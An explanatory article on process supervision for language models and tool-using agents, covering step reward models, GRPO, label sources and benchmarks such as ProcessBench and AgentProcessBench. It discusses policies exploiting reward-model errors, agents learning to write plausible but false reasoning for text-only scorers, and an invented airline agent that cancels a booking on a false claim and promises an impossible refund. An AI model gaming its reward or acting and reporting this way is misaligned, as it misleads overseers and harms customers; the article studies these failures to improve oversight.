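# Process supervision for tool-using AI agents: step rewards from tool logs, tests and environment changes

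## What is process supervision, and how did it work in mathematics?

Process supervision is a way to train a language model, or to choose among its outputs, by having a person or program judge each step of its work. The alternative, outcome supervision, judges only the final result. Researchers first compared the two in detail in 2022 and 2023, on written mathematics, where a step is a line or short paragraph of a solution. They have since begun to apply process supervision to agents, which are language models that repeatedly use tools, such as a web browser or code interpreter, and see the results. Much of the vocabulary and many of the methods still come from the work on mathematics.

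A small sum shows the difference. Anna buys 3 pens at £1.50 each and pays with a £10 note. How much change does she get? Suppose a model writes:

1. 3 + 1.50 = 4.50, so the pens cost £4.50.
2. 10 − 4.50 = 5.50, so the change is £5.50.

The answer is right, but in step 1 the model added the number of pens to the price instead of multiplying. The answer is still correct because 3 and 1.5 happen to have the same sum and product. Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks, while process supervision marks step 1 as an error. Training that rewards the whole solution also rewards adding, which for 4 pens gives £5.50 instead of £6.

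### Process reward models and their two uses

People cannot read every solution a model writes during training, so researchers train a second model to judge them. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. It is usually a language model fine-tuned on solutions whose steps are labeled "correct" or "incorrect", and for each step it outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the step is correct. An outcome reward model (ORM) outputs one such number for the whole solution. Some newer PRMs, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies as generative, write a critique of each step before scoring it.

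One use of a PRM is best-of-N selection, which means sampling N solutions to the same problem and keeping the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model that wrote them. It requires a rule for combining each solution's step scores into one, and the choice of rule can change which solution is selected. For example, if a five-step solution scores 0.95 on every step and a two-step solution scores 0.90 on both, multiplying the step scores selects the shorter solution (0.81 against 0.77), while taking the lowest selects the longer one (0.95 against 0.90).

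The other use is reinforcement learning, which does change the model. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule for choosing the next action. In mathematics, an action is the next piece of text. A rollout is one run of the policy, from the start of a task or from an intermediate state. Training makes the actions in good rollouts more likely and those in bad rollouts less likely. Good and bad are relative to the average alternative, and the advantage of an action or rollout is how much better it did than that average.

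Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, estimates the advantage by comparing attempts at the same problem. The policy makes a group of attempts, each attempt *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ, and its advantage is

advantage of *i* = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The successful attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that computes the sample standard deviation, dividing by three instead of four, gives +1.5 and −0.5.) Training then raises the probability of every token in the first attempt and lowers it for every token in the other three.

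If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The only term left in the gradient from *DeepSeekMath* is a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, so the policy learns nothing about the problem. The same happens if all four succeed. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), such uniform groups are especially common early in training and on very hard problems. *DAPO* (2025) introduced a popular remedy, which is to keep sampling and discard every problem on which all attempts succeed or all fail. This keeps each training batch informative, but it also discards the problems that the policy cannot yet solve.

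Step rewards can avoid this problem, because four failed attempts may contain different numbers of good steps and a PRM can score them differently. They also address a second weakness of outcome-only GRPO, which gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If an attempt fails because of one slip among nine sound steps, training makes all ten steps less likely. Working out which steps caused a success or failure is called credit assignment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that when GRPO runs on step rewards, it normalizes them and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized rewards from its step onward. If a two-step solution has normalized rewards of +1 and −1.5, the tokens of step 1 get −0.5 and those of step 2 get −1.5, so the good step is still penalized for the later mistake, but less than the bad step.

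A PRM is a learned model that makes errors, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on PRM scores can learn to exploit those errors without reasoning any better.

### The first two comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two approaches. The DeepMind team used a base model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. For the outcome-based approach, they prompted the model with five worked examples and then trained it by reinforcement learning on the final answer only. For the process-based approach, they fine-tuned it to imitate complete human-written solutions. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of solutions with a *right* answer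 that contain at least one wrong step, as judged by human raters.

Final-answer error was similar for the two approaches, at 23.5% for outcome supervision and 22.3% for process supervision, but trace error was 19.8% for outcome supervision and 11.4% for process supervision. The trace figures are rough. They fall to 7.9% and 4.8% if a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, and rise to 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough. Process supervision has the lower trace error under either rule. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. The outcome-trained model's solution contains the line "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reaches the correct total of 12 masks in two days.

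The same group also trained a PRM on 9,856 step labels, which came from annotators marking the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions. When this PRM chose among 96 samples from the fine-tuned model, final-answer error fell to 14.1% and trace error to 3.5%. An ORM did almost as well, at 14.8% and 4.4%. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels, which recorded only whether the final answer was right, 77% of the time. The ORM had apparently learned to check steps because that was easier than working out the answer, which probably explains why it did almost as well as the PRM. The group cautioned that this might hold only in domains like mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

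In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. They used MATH, a dataset of competition problems, and models fine-tuned from GPT-4. Their labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly showed labelers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since these were certain to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. In a smaller simulation, this made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient as using a random sample.

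Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models by best-of-N selection on 500 held-out problems. With 1,860 solutions to choose from on each problem, they report that the PRM's choice was correct on 78.2% of problems, the ORM's on 72.4%, and a majority vote among the answers on 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. The PRM also led on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams that the base model could not have seen, scoring 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

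That headline comparison was confounded because the ORM had trained on a different and much larger set of solutions. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers trained small reward models on identical solutions, with the large PRM replacing the human labelers. Process supervision beat outcome supervision at every data size, whether the outcome labels came from final-answer checking or from the large PRM.

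DeepMind's study found a near tie on final answers, while OpenAI's later study found a clear win for process supervision. In the OpenAI paper, Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to scale. In their own curves, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison DeepMind had made. Their problems were also harder, with longer solutions and more places to go wrong. They describe the DeepMind study as finding that process supervision needed less data, but its abstract reports that outcome supervision reached similar final-answer error with less labeling, since a final answer takes one to four tokens and a written solution takes hundreds.

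Another difference is that the DeepMind group trained policies with reinforcement learning, while the OpenAI group deliberately did not and used its reward models only to choose among finished solutions. The PRM800K results therefore show that step labels produce a better reward model for choosing solutions, but they don't show how well a policy would learn from that model.

### Where step labels come from

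Both groups got their labels from human annotators, who are expensive and disagree on hard problems. For *ProcessBench*, a test set described below, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics and gave them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more were added if they disagreed. The team still discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed on where the first error was.

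**Monte Carlo continuations** replace the annotator with repeated sampling. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To label a step, they had a language model finish the solution from that point N times and checked the final answers. The soft label is the fraction of answers that are correct. The hard label is 1 if at least one is correct and 0 otherwise. For example, if 3 of 8 answers are correct, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

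This method needs only a known final answer and computing time, and the team used it to label about 440,000 solutions. With four continuations per step, the hard labels were 86% accurate on 160 steps that the team annotated by hand. More continuations made the labels less accurate, because a hard label marks a step as good if at least one continuation succeeds. Suppose a model that continues from a wrong step recovers by luck one time in ten. The chance that the wrong step is marked good is then 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. Soft labels do not have this fault, but PRMs trained on either kind performed about the same, and the team used hard labels because they were simpler to train on.

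Both kinds of label share a deeper limitation. They measure whether the solution can still succeed from here, which is a different thing from whether the step is correct. Step 1 of the pen sum would get a perfect score, because anyone who continues from £4.50 will reach the right change. (Researchers also use Monte Carlo labels for agents, where continuing from the middle of a task is harder to arrange.)

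The labels were still good enough to be useful. Wang and colleagues used them in reinforcement learning with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO, and rewarded the policy after each step. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. These results were about two points better than with an ORM as the only source of reward, which gave 81.8% and 31.3%. After the step-reward training, however, picking solutions by PRM score on MATH did slightly worse than a majority vote (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang and colleagues suspected that the PRM was no longer good enough to evaluate the improved policy.

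**Formal checkers** can settle whether a step is valid, provided that it is written in a formal language. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, built a method called FOVER on two such tools: Z3, an automatic logic solver, and Isabelle, a proof assistant. Their illustration has three premises: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The task is to show C. A model writes two steps:

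1. From "A implies B" and A, conclude B.
2. From B and "A implies B", conclude C.

For each step, the checker tests whether the stated premises could be true while the conclusion is false. This is impossible for step 1, so the step is valid. It is possible for step 2, because A and B can be true and C false without contradiction. The model cited the wrong premise, so the checker labels the step an error even though C follows from the full set of premises. The pen sum contains the same kind of mistake, but here the checker detects it.

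FOVER produced 40,000 labeled steps this way, half from logic puzzles and half from formal proofs about grade-school word problems. PRMs trained on them also got better at judging ordinary written mathematics, but the gains in best-of-7 selection were small. Average accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with one base model and from 64.8% to 66.2% with another. The training also made the PRMs too strict about minor details. For example, one lowered a step's score to 0.68 because it rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which did no harm.

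*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets cheaper step labels from inside a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. It estimates a step's reliability from how decisively the model routes the step's tokens. PRMs trained on these scores matched or beat two other automatic methods in all 30 settings tested. However, the scores measure something like confidence, and a model can be confident in a step that is wrong.

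### How well can models find the first error?

Best-of-N tests a PRM only indirectly, since a poor PRM can still pick a right answer when most of the candidates are right. ProcessBench tests it directly, using 3,400 written solutions to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. The model must identify the first wrong step or declare the whole solution correct. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones. A model that is right on 80% of the flawed solutions and 40% of the correct ones scores 53, and a model that never reports an error scores 0.

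Among the test's solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two sets of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models of 2024, so the exact rates are dated. But the trend suggests that Monte Carlo labeling is less reliable on harder problems, because it uses correct final answers as evidence of correct steps.

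These were some of the first scores, from December 2024:

| Judge | Source of its step labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | Monte Carlo continuations | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo continuations | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human annotators | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | None | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
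| o1-mini, prompted | None | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels did poorly overall and very badly on hard problems. PRMs trained on human labels did better. A general model with a plain prompt outperformed both, and o1-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, did far better than everything else.

PRMs have improved since. In 2025, FOVER's labels raised one PRM's AUROC on the ProcessBench problems from 75.9 to 85.8 and another's from 67.4 to 77.3. AUROC is the probability (here in percent) that a correct step scores higher than an incorrect one, so these figures are not comparable with those in the table. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reported F1 scores for several current PRMs. Its own method beat a conventionally supervised PRM trained in the same set-up by 9.2%, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM,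 a 2025 model trained with much more step-level supervision, still had the best overall result. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which nobody had checked step by step, scored very low. Good step labels therefore remain hard to replace. Among general models, o1-mini is now two years and several generations old, and the frontier models of late 2026 very probably find errors in this kind of mathematics more reliably than it did, which is one reason some researchers doubt that a separate PRM is needed.

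### Why mathematics suited the method

Much of this success depended on the nature of mathematics. A judge who has the question and the lines so far has everything needed to assess the next line. Retrying a step takes only computing time. To label step 4, Math-Shepherd gives the model the same first four lines eight times. All eight continuations start from the same state, because writing a line of algebra changes nothing outside the solution. The answer is also easy to check. On GSM8K, a program only has to compare two whole numbers.

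Uesato and colleagues pointed out another advantage. In mathematics, a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding right answers also tends to reward right steps. They expected this effect to be weaker in other domains, and the ProcessBench figures suggest that it weakens even within mathematics as the problems get harder.

*PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for models that look up documents as they reason, notes that most existing PRM work is on formal reasoning, where logic can determine whether a step is correct. A step that includes a search also has to agree with what the search returned. For agents in general, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers have to estimate its value from the task's final outcome.

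## What changes when the steps are tool calls?

A tool call can cancel a booking, delete a file or return information that the model could not have obtained otherwise, while a line of algebra only adds text to a solution. Judging a tool call therefore requires knowing what the tool did as well as what the model wrote.

### The agent's loop

Researchers usually describe an agent's work as a loop. In the notation of *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), each turn *t* has four parts:

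- The environment is in a state *s*ₜ, which covers everything true of it at that moment, such as every row of an airline's database.
- The agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, such as a tool result or a message from a customer.
- It chooses an action *a*ₜ on the basis of the history so far, *h*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ).
- The environment moves to a new state, *s*ₜ₊₁ ~ *P*(· | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). This is the transition, and the "~" means that chance may play a part in it.

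The formal name is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees *o*ₜ but never the whole of *s*ₜ.

A written solution is a simple case of the same loop. The state is the problem plus the lines so far, all of it visible, and the transition appends the next line. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats ordinary training on single answers as a loop with one turn, in which the prompt is the only state and the whole answer is the only action. For agents, it distinguishes text, which doesn't change the environment, from structured actions, which either fetch information or change the environment.

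The customer-service tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) show the loop in practice. The agent reads and writes a shop's or airline's database through tool calls. Each tool is a short Python function, so the database always responds to a given call in the same way. Another language model plays the customer and may answer the same message differently on different runs. The agent's messages to the customer don't change the database, but they can change what the customer does next.

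### A flight change that goes wrong

Here is an invented example. A customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight to a new date, and the agent takes five steps:

1. It looks up the booking. The record shows that the customer bought the ticket three days ago.
2. It looks up the refund policy. A refund requires cancellation within 24 hours of purchase.
3. It writes "The customer bought this ticket today, so it is refundable" and cancels the booking. The call succeeds.
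4. It books a seat on the new date. The call succeeds.
5. It promises the customer a refund of the old fare.

No refund arrives, and the customer has paid for two tickets. Yet all four tool calls succeeded, and the customer has the flight they asked for. The mistake is in step 3, where the agent's statement contradicts the record from step 1. The agent should have told the customer that the ticket was no longer refundable and asked whether to go ahead.

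### Why these steps are harder to judge

Step 3 looks like sound reasoning when read alone. The error is visible only when the step is compared with the booking record, and if the agent had skipped step 1, even the full transcript would not contain the purchase date. In mathematics, by contrast, everything the judge needs is on the page. There can also be hidden state that the agent cannot inspect directly. In the telecom tasks that *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added to the earlier benchmark, a setting on the customer's phone may cause the fault, and the agent has to ask the customer to check it.

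A successful call is weak evidence that the step was right, because tools enforce some rules and not others. In τ-bench, a call returns an error if it uses a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. But the agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for, and the booking tool doesn't check that number against the baggage policy. Similarly, the airline's software allows the cancellation in step 3, and the policy is the only reason not to cancel.

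Some effects are also permanent. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where a model can often go back and repair an error, with sending an email by mistake or deleting an essential file. If the airline's agent noticed its error at step 5, apologizing would not recover the fare. Permanent effects also make it harder to label steps with Math-Shepherd's method, because running eight continuations from just after step 3 would require eight copies of the airline's database as it was at that point.

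Some steps are worth taking even though they achieve nothing visible. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to look around, and a search that finds nothing may still rule something out. If training penalizes every such step, the agent may learn to guess instead of checking.

Agents can also reach the same result by different routes. For example, the airline's agent could have read the policy before the booking. Yao and colleagues deal with this by writing each task so that only one final database is correct, while the conversation and the lookups may vary. Their program compares the final database with the correct one and checks that the agent's replies contain the required facts. They acknowledge that an agent can pass this test and still break the rules, for instance by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm.

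That last fault is an error of omission, so each action in the log may look acceptable. A step-by-step judge can only mark steps that exist, so it has to mark down one of them for the missing step. In the flight example, the natural choice is the cancellation, since that was the last moment when asking the customer would have helped.

### What counts as a step?

For agents, a step is usually one turn, including its text and any tool call. *Agent Lightning* (2025), a system for training agents, treats everything the model generates in one call as a single action. *DRACO* (2026) defines a step as roughly one turn, or one block of code, and gives every token in it the same advantage. Under either definition, the false sentence and the cancellation in step 3 receive a single score.

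*VETTA* (2026) divides credit more finely, giving each turn an advantage and then adjusting it token by token. In one successful household task, the agent walked to a desk, picked up a book and switched on a lamp. These turns received advantages of 1.49, 2.35 and 1.88. Within the second turn, the adjustment added 0.18 for the word "take" and subtracted 0.70 for the word "from".

Assigning credit in smaller units does not always help. *ProCredit* (2026) compared assigning the same progress reward by turn and by token. On the main measure of task completion, crediting by turn scored 8.3 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points higher with a 9-billion one, and the two methods tied at 35 billion. However, the token version only spread each turn's reward across its tokens, without adding information about which tokens mattered. The result is therefore stronger evidence against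 diluting a reward than against token-level credit in general.

Coarser steps create a different problem because they can hide evidence a judge needs. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took finished trajectories and replaced several tool calls with one higher-level action, as happens when a developer wraps a routine in a single tool. Of the verdicts that language-model judges had got right on the full record, 31.0% became wrong or unusable. The figure was 30.9% when the hidden work belonged to a sub-agent, and 20.3% when a compacted history replaced the earlier turns. Restoring the details recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. Some of the unusable verdicts were refusals to judge, which is a reasonable response to missing evidence. If the airline had wrapped steps 1 to 4 in one "change flight" tool, a judge would see a successful change and a promise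 of a refund, with nothing to connect them.

### Six common test environments

Much of the research on agents uses a small number of shared environments:

- **ALFWorld** is a simulated household in which the agent carries out chores through text commands.
- **WebShop** is a simulated online store in which the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description.
- **BFCL**, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments, including over several turns.
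- **GAIA** poses questions that take web research, and sometimes work with files, to answer.
- **τ²-bench** simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, with rules that the agent must follow.
- **SWE-bench** asks the agent to fix real issues from GitHub software projects, and tests check the result.

These environments mostly report whether the agent succeeded at the whole task. Two benchmarks from 2026 reuse some of them to measure how well a model can judge single steps.

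### Choosing between two actions

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) collects 984 cases from the tool-use test sets BFCL, GTA, ToolTalk and ToolSandbox. Each case contains the history up to some step, descriptions of the tools, a correct action and a plausible incorrect one. The judge has to pick the correct action, so guessing scores 50%.

The team made the pairs in two ways. In "offline" sampling, they followed a reference solution up to some step and asked a model for the next action. If the model's action used a different tool or different main arguments from the reference action, they paired the two. This isolates a single mistake after a correct history, but it can mislabel a valid alternative route as an error. In "online" sampling, which they used for BFCL and ToolSandbox, a model attempted the whole task. The team kept the failed attempts and had another language model,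 which could consult a reference, identify the first wrong step and write a correction.

Three language models then voted on whether the "correct" action was better. The team kept pairs with unanimous approval, discarded those with unanimous rejection and had people check some of the split votes. On a sample of 100 results, the models' verdicts matched human judgment 96% of the time.

One BFCL case shows why the task is hard. A user asks an agent to find files with "test" in their names and then copy the images and text files into a folder called `backup_tests`. The incorrect action runs `cp` with full file paths, which would work on an ordinary computer, but this environment's `cp` accepts only names in the current directory. The correct action is to change directory first. Both actions reflect what the user wants, and only the tool's description and the current directory show which one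 will work.

These are the main results on the 445 cases that the team held out for testing, in percent:

| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | ToolSandbox | BFCL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM-GRPO (trained on tool use) | 84.7 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.4 | 78.6 |
| Claude-4.5-haiku, prompted | 91.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 45.9 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 87.3 | 82.5 | 83.7 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash, prompted | 90.1 | 86.7 | 75.3 | 40.8 | 73.2 |
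| Llemma-7b-prm (mathematics) | 41.5 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 45.0 | 52.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (mathematics) | 59.3 | 33.6 | 57.7 | 53.0 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (mathematics) | 29.7 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 36.9 | 50.8 |

The mathematics models average about 51 to 53%, barely above chance. Li and colleagues conclude that training on mathematical reasoning does not transfer directly to tool use. This is unsurprising, since written derivations don't teach a model to compare a call with a tool's description or keep track of the current directory. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is right on 29.7% of the GTA cases and 69.4% of the ToolTalk cases. This gap suggests that it has firm preferences between actions, largely unrelated to which one is correct, rather than just guessing.

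ToolPRM-GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to pick the correct action, has the highest average. But its lead comes entirely from BFCL, one of its two sources of training data. Without the BFCL column, it averages 76.0%, while the three prompted models average 84 to 85%. BFCL and the other training source, ToolSandbox, also supplied over half of the test cases, although the team excluded test cases that shared an instruction with training cases.

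On BFCL, GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-haiku scored below chance when asked to choose the correct action, even though both had voted on the labels for those cases. In the online cases, one model wrote the correct action and another wrote the incorrect one, so the two actions may differ in style as well as quality. A model trained on such pairs could learn to choose by style. This is only one possible explanation, but the 86.4% score is weak evidence of better judgment.

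The better evidence for tool-specific training comes from the GTA and ToolTalk benchmarks, which supplied no training data. On these benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the base model Qwen3-4B's average score from 64.9% to 79.0%. Two versions trained by imitation fell to 51.6% and 56.0%, so the training method mattered as much as the data.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a judge's benchmark score predicts how much it helps an agent in practice. They used various judges to guide a best-of-8 search on GTA and BFCL. Judges with higher benchmark scores brought larger gains, and those scoring below 50% often made the agent perform worse than it did without a judge.

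### Labeling every step

Choosing between two actions is easier than the job a process reward model has during training, where it must score each step with no alternative beside it. AgentProcessBench tests this directly. It contains 1,000 trajectories from five models on 200 tasks, drawn equally from GAIA, BFCL, τ²-bench and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. Human experts labeled all 8,509 agent steps:

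- **+1** for a step that is correct and moves the task forward, such as a well-chosen tool call or the correction of an earlier error.
- **0** for a reasonable step with little effect, such as opening a valid link that returns an error.
- **−1** for a step that is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's result, breaking a rule or repeating a failed action unchanged.

An error-propagation rule also gives −1 to every later step that depends on a mistake, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. The labels for the flight example would be +1, +1, −1, −1, −1. Step 4 would probably get +1 if judged alone, because the customer did ask for that flight, but it gets −1 because it relies on a refund that will never come.

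The labels show that a trajectory's final result is a poor guide to whether its steps were correct. In failed trajectories, 64.3% of the steps were correct on BFCL and 47.3% on τ²-bench. Outcome-only GRPO would make all of these correct steps less likely. In successful trajectories, between 3.8% and 14.0% of the steps were wrong, depending on the source, and outcome-only training would reinforce these errors.

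A weak agent can still have a high share of correct steps. The smallest of the five models had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, which left it less time to make mistakes.

Fan and colleagues asked 20 language models to label the same steps. The best, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview in its thinking mode, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps but found the first error in only 65.8% of trajectories. (A trajectory with no errors counts as a success if the model reports none.) The error-propagation rule helps explain the gap. A model that accepts step 3 of the flight example and rejects steps 4 and 5 labels four of the five steps correctly but misses the first error, which is the decision that caused the loss. On the longest quarter of trajectories, first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points, depending on the model.

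The best model's 81.6% was not far below the rate at which people agreed with each other on single steps. Two annotators, who could see suggestions from language models, agreed on 89.1% of steps. When a separate group relabeled 100 trajectories without the suggestions, its labels matched the originals 84.1% of the time. Models newer than those of early 2026 may have caught up with people. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that a model agreed with people less about an agent's process than about its outcome in all three settings tested, and attributes this to process being more subjective to judge.

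The strongest closed model and the strongest open model both gave +1 too often, and they frequently mistook neutral steps for helpful ones. A search's usefulness may become clear only several turns later, when the agent uses the results or fails to. In training, the bias toward +1 would reward steps that deserve no reward and some that deserve a penalty.

Even imperfect step labels helped choose among eight attempts at each GAIA task. Five models acted as judges. Choosing the first attempt that the judge considered successful gave between 35.9% and 56.6% accuracy. Using step labels to choose among all the attempts that the judge considered successful raised accuracy for all five judges, to between 43.4% and 64.2%. Only three of them beat a majority vote, which scored 49.1%. A perfect selector would have scored 77.4%.

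These gains were measured on few questions. Every percentage in the comparison matches a whole number of correct answers out of 53, so the test probably had 53 questions. Two of the five improvements amount to one extra correct answer each, and the largest amounts to eight.

The propagation rule had mixed effects on selection. Judging each step independently lowered the score of the best judge, DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, from 64.2% to 50.9%, but raised the same model's score without thinking from 49.1% to 52.8%. Propagating blame along a chain of steps seems to help only when the judge can find where the chain begins.

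### Learning to find errors from final verdicts

Human step labels are expensive, so a judge that could learn to find errors from final results alone would be useful. DeepMind's outcome reward model apparently did this in mathematics.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with a method called TIPS. The judge reads a solution or trajectory, reasons in writing, labels each step and then gives a verdict on the whole. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. The hope is that the judge will learn to check steps because checking leads to better verdicts.

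This worked very well in mathematics. On ProcessBench, two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 and 24.9 points of F1, and the better one reached 85.2, the highest score of any trained PRM in the comparison. Trained on agent trajectories, the same two models gained only 2.5 and 5.4 points of first-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench, reaching 45.0% and 49.1%. The gains are not strictly comparable because the two measures differ, but the contrast is large. An 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.5 points on average but got worse on HotpotQA.

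The paper explains the difference with an inequality:

*I*(*Z*; *Y* | *R*) ≥ *H*(*D* | *R*) − *H*_b(*P*ₑ) − *H*(*D* | *Y*, *R*)

The left side is how much information the judge's written reasoning, *Z*, contains about the true step labels, *Y*. On the right, *H*(*D* | *R*) is the uncertainty about the true outcome, *D*, given only *R*, the judge's internal representation of the input before it starts to reason. The next term is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate, *P*ₑ. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if the judge knew every step label.

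Suppose the outcome is a coin toss before the judge reasons, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the judge's verdicts are wrong 11% of the time, which leaves about 0.5 bits. In mathematics, the step labels nearly settle the outcome, so the uncertainty remaining once they are known is close to 0, and the judge's reasoning must contain at least about 0.5 bits of information about the steps. If 0.5 bits of uncertainty remain after the labels are known, that minimum drops to 0. The judge may still learn to check steps, but verdicts this accurate no longer require it.

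Fan, Cong and their coauthors argue that agent tasks are closer to the second case. An agent may fail because it never took a necessary action, gathered too little evidence or explored without result, and none of these necessarily involves a clearly wrong step. A judge can therefore learn to recognize that an agent failed without learning where the failure began.

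## Why is a plausible written trace not enough?

Most agents write something before each tool call, such as a description of the situation and a plan. For reasoning models, researchers usually call this written trace the chain of thought. It is easy to collect, and a language model can grade it without access to the tools, which makes it a convenient basis for step rewards. But a convincing explanation can be false or have little to do with the action, and a policy rewarded for convincing explanations can learn to write them without acting any better.

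### When the facts are not in the text

In step 3 of the flight example, the agent writes "The customer bought this ticket today, so it is refundable" and cancels the booking. The same text would be correct for a customer who had bought the ticket that day, so a scorer with access to the text and the cancellation, but not the booking record, cannot detect the error.

Let *p* be the share of occasions on which the sentence is true when the agent writes it. A scorer that approves the step is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and a scorer that rejects it is wrong with probability *p*. One that approves at random, with probability *q*, is wrong with probability *q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*, which lies between the two. For any scorer that sees only the text, therefore,

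error rate ≥ min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.7, the error rate is at least 30%. The scorer's best option is to approve every time, which lets through every wrongful cancellation. A more capable scorer would do no better, because it still wouldn't have the purchase date. Giving a score instead of a verdict doesn't help either, because the best-calibrated score is 0.7 for both the true sentence and the false one.

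Training can also change *p*. If the sentence gets the same reward whether or not it is true, the agent will write it more often, including to customers for whom it is false. Suppose 20% of customers bought their ticket that day and the agent ends up writing the sentence to all of them. Then *p* falls to 0.2, and a scorer that still approves the sentence is wrong 80% of the time.

The bound is zero when the text is enough to judge the step, as it usually is in mathematics. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues write the score of a standard PRM as *r*ₜ = σ(*f*(*x*, *s*₁:ₜ)), where *x* is the problem, *s*₁:ₜ is the solution so far and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. These inputs are enough to judge an agent's step only if they include the tool results and the agent made the call that reveals the missing fact.

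A judge that sees only an agent's final reply cannot detect a fault that leaves the reply unchanged. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested this by pairing faulty agent runs with clean originals. Four of the fault types left the final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the reply had identical input for both runs in a pair. Its verdicts differed on 1 of 200 such pairs, because of slight randomness in how the model was served. A judge with the same instructions that also saw the steps told every pair apart.

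The share of faults that a judge flags means little without the share of sound runs that it also flags. In one session, a reply-only judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the clean originals just as often. In a later session, its rate fell to between 20% and 26%, although its input had not changed.

### Does the reasoning drive the action?

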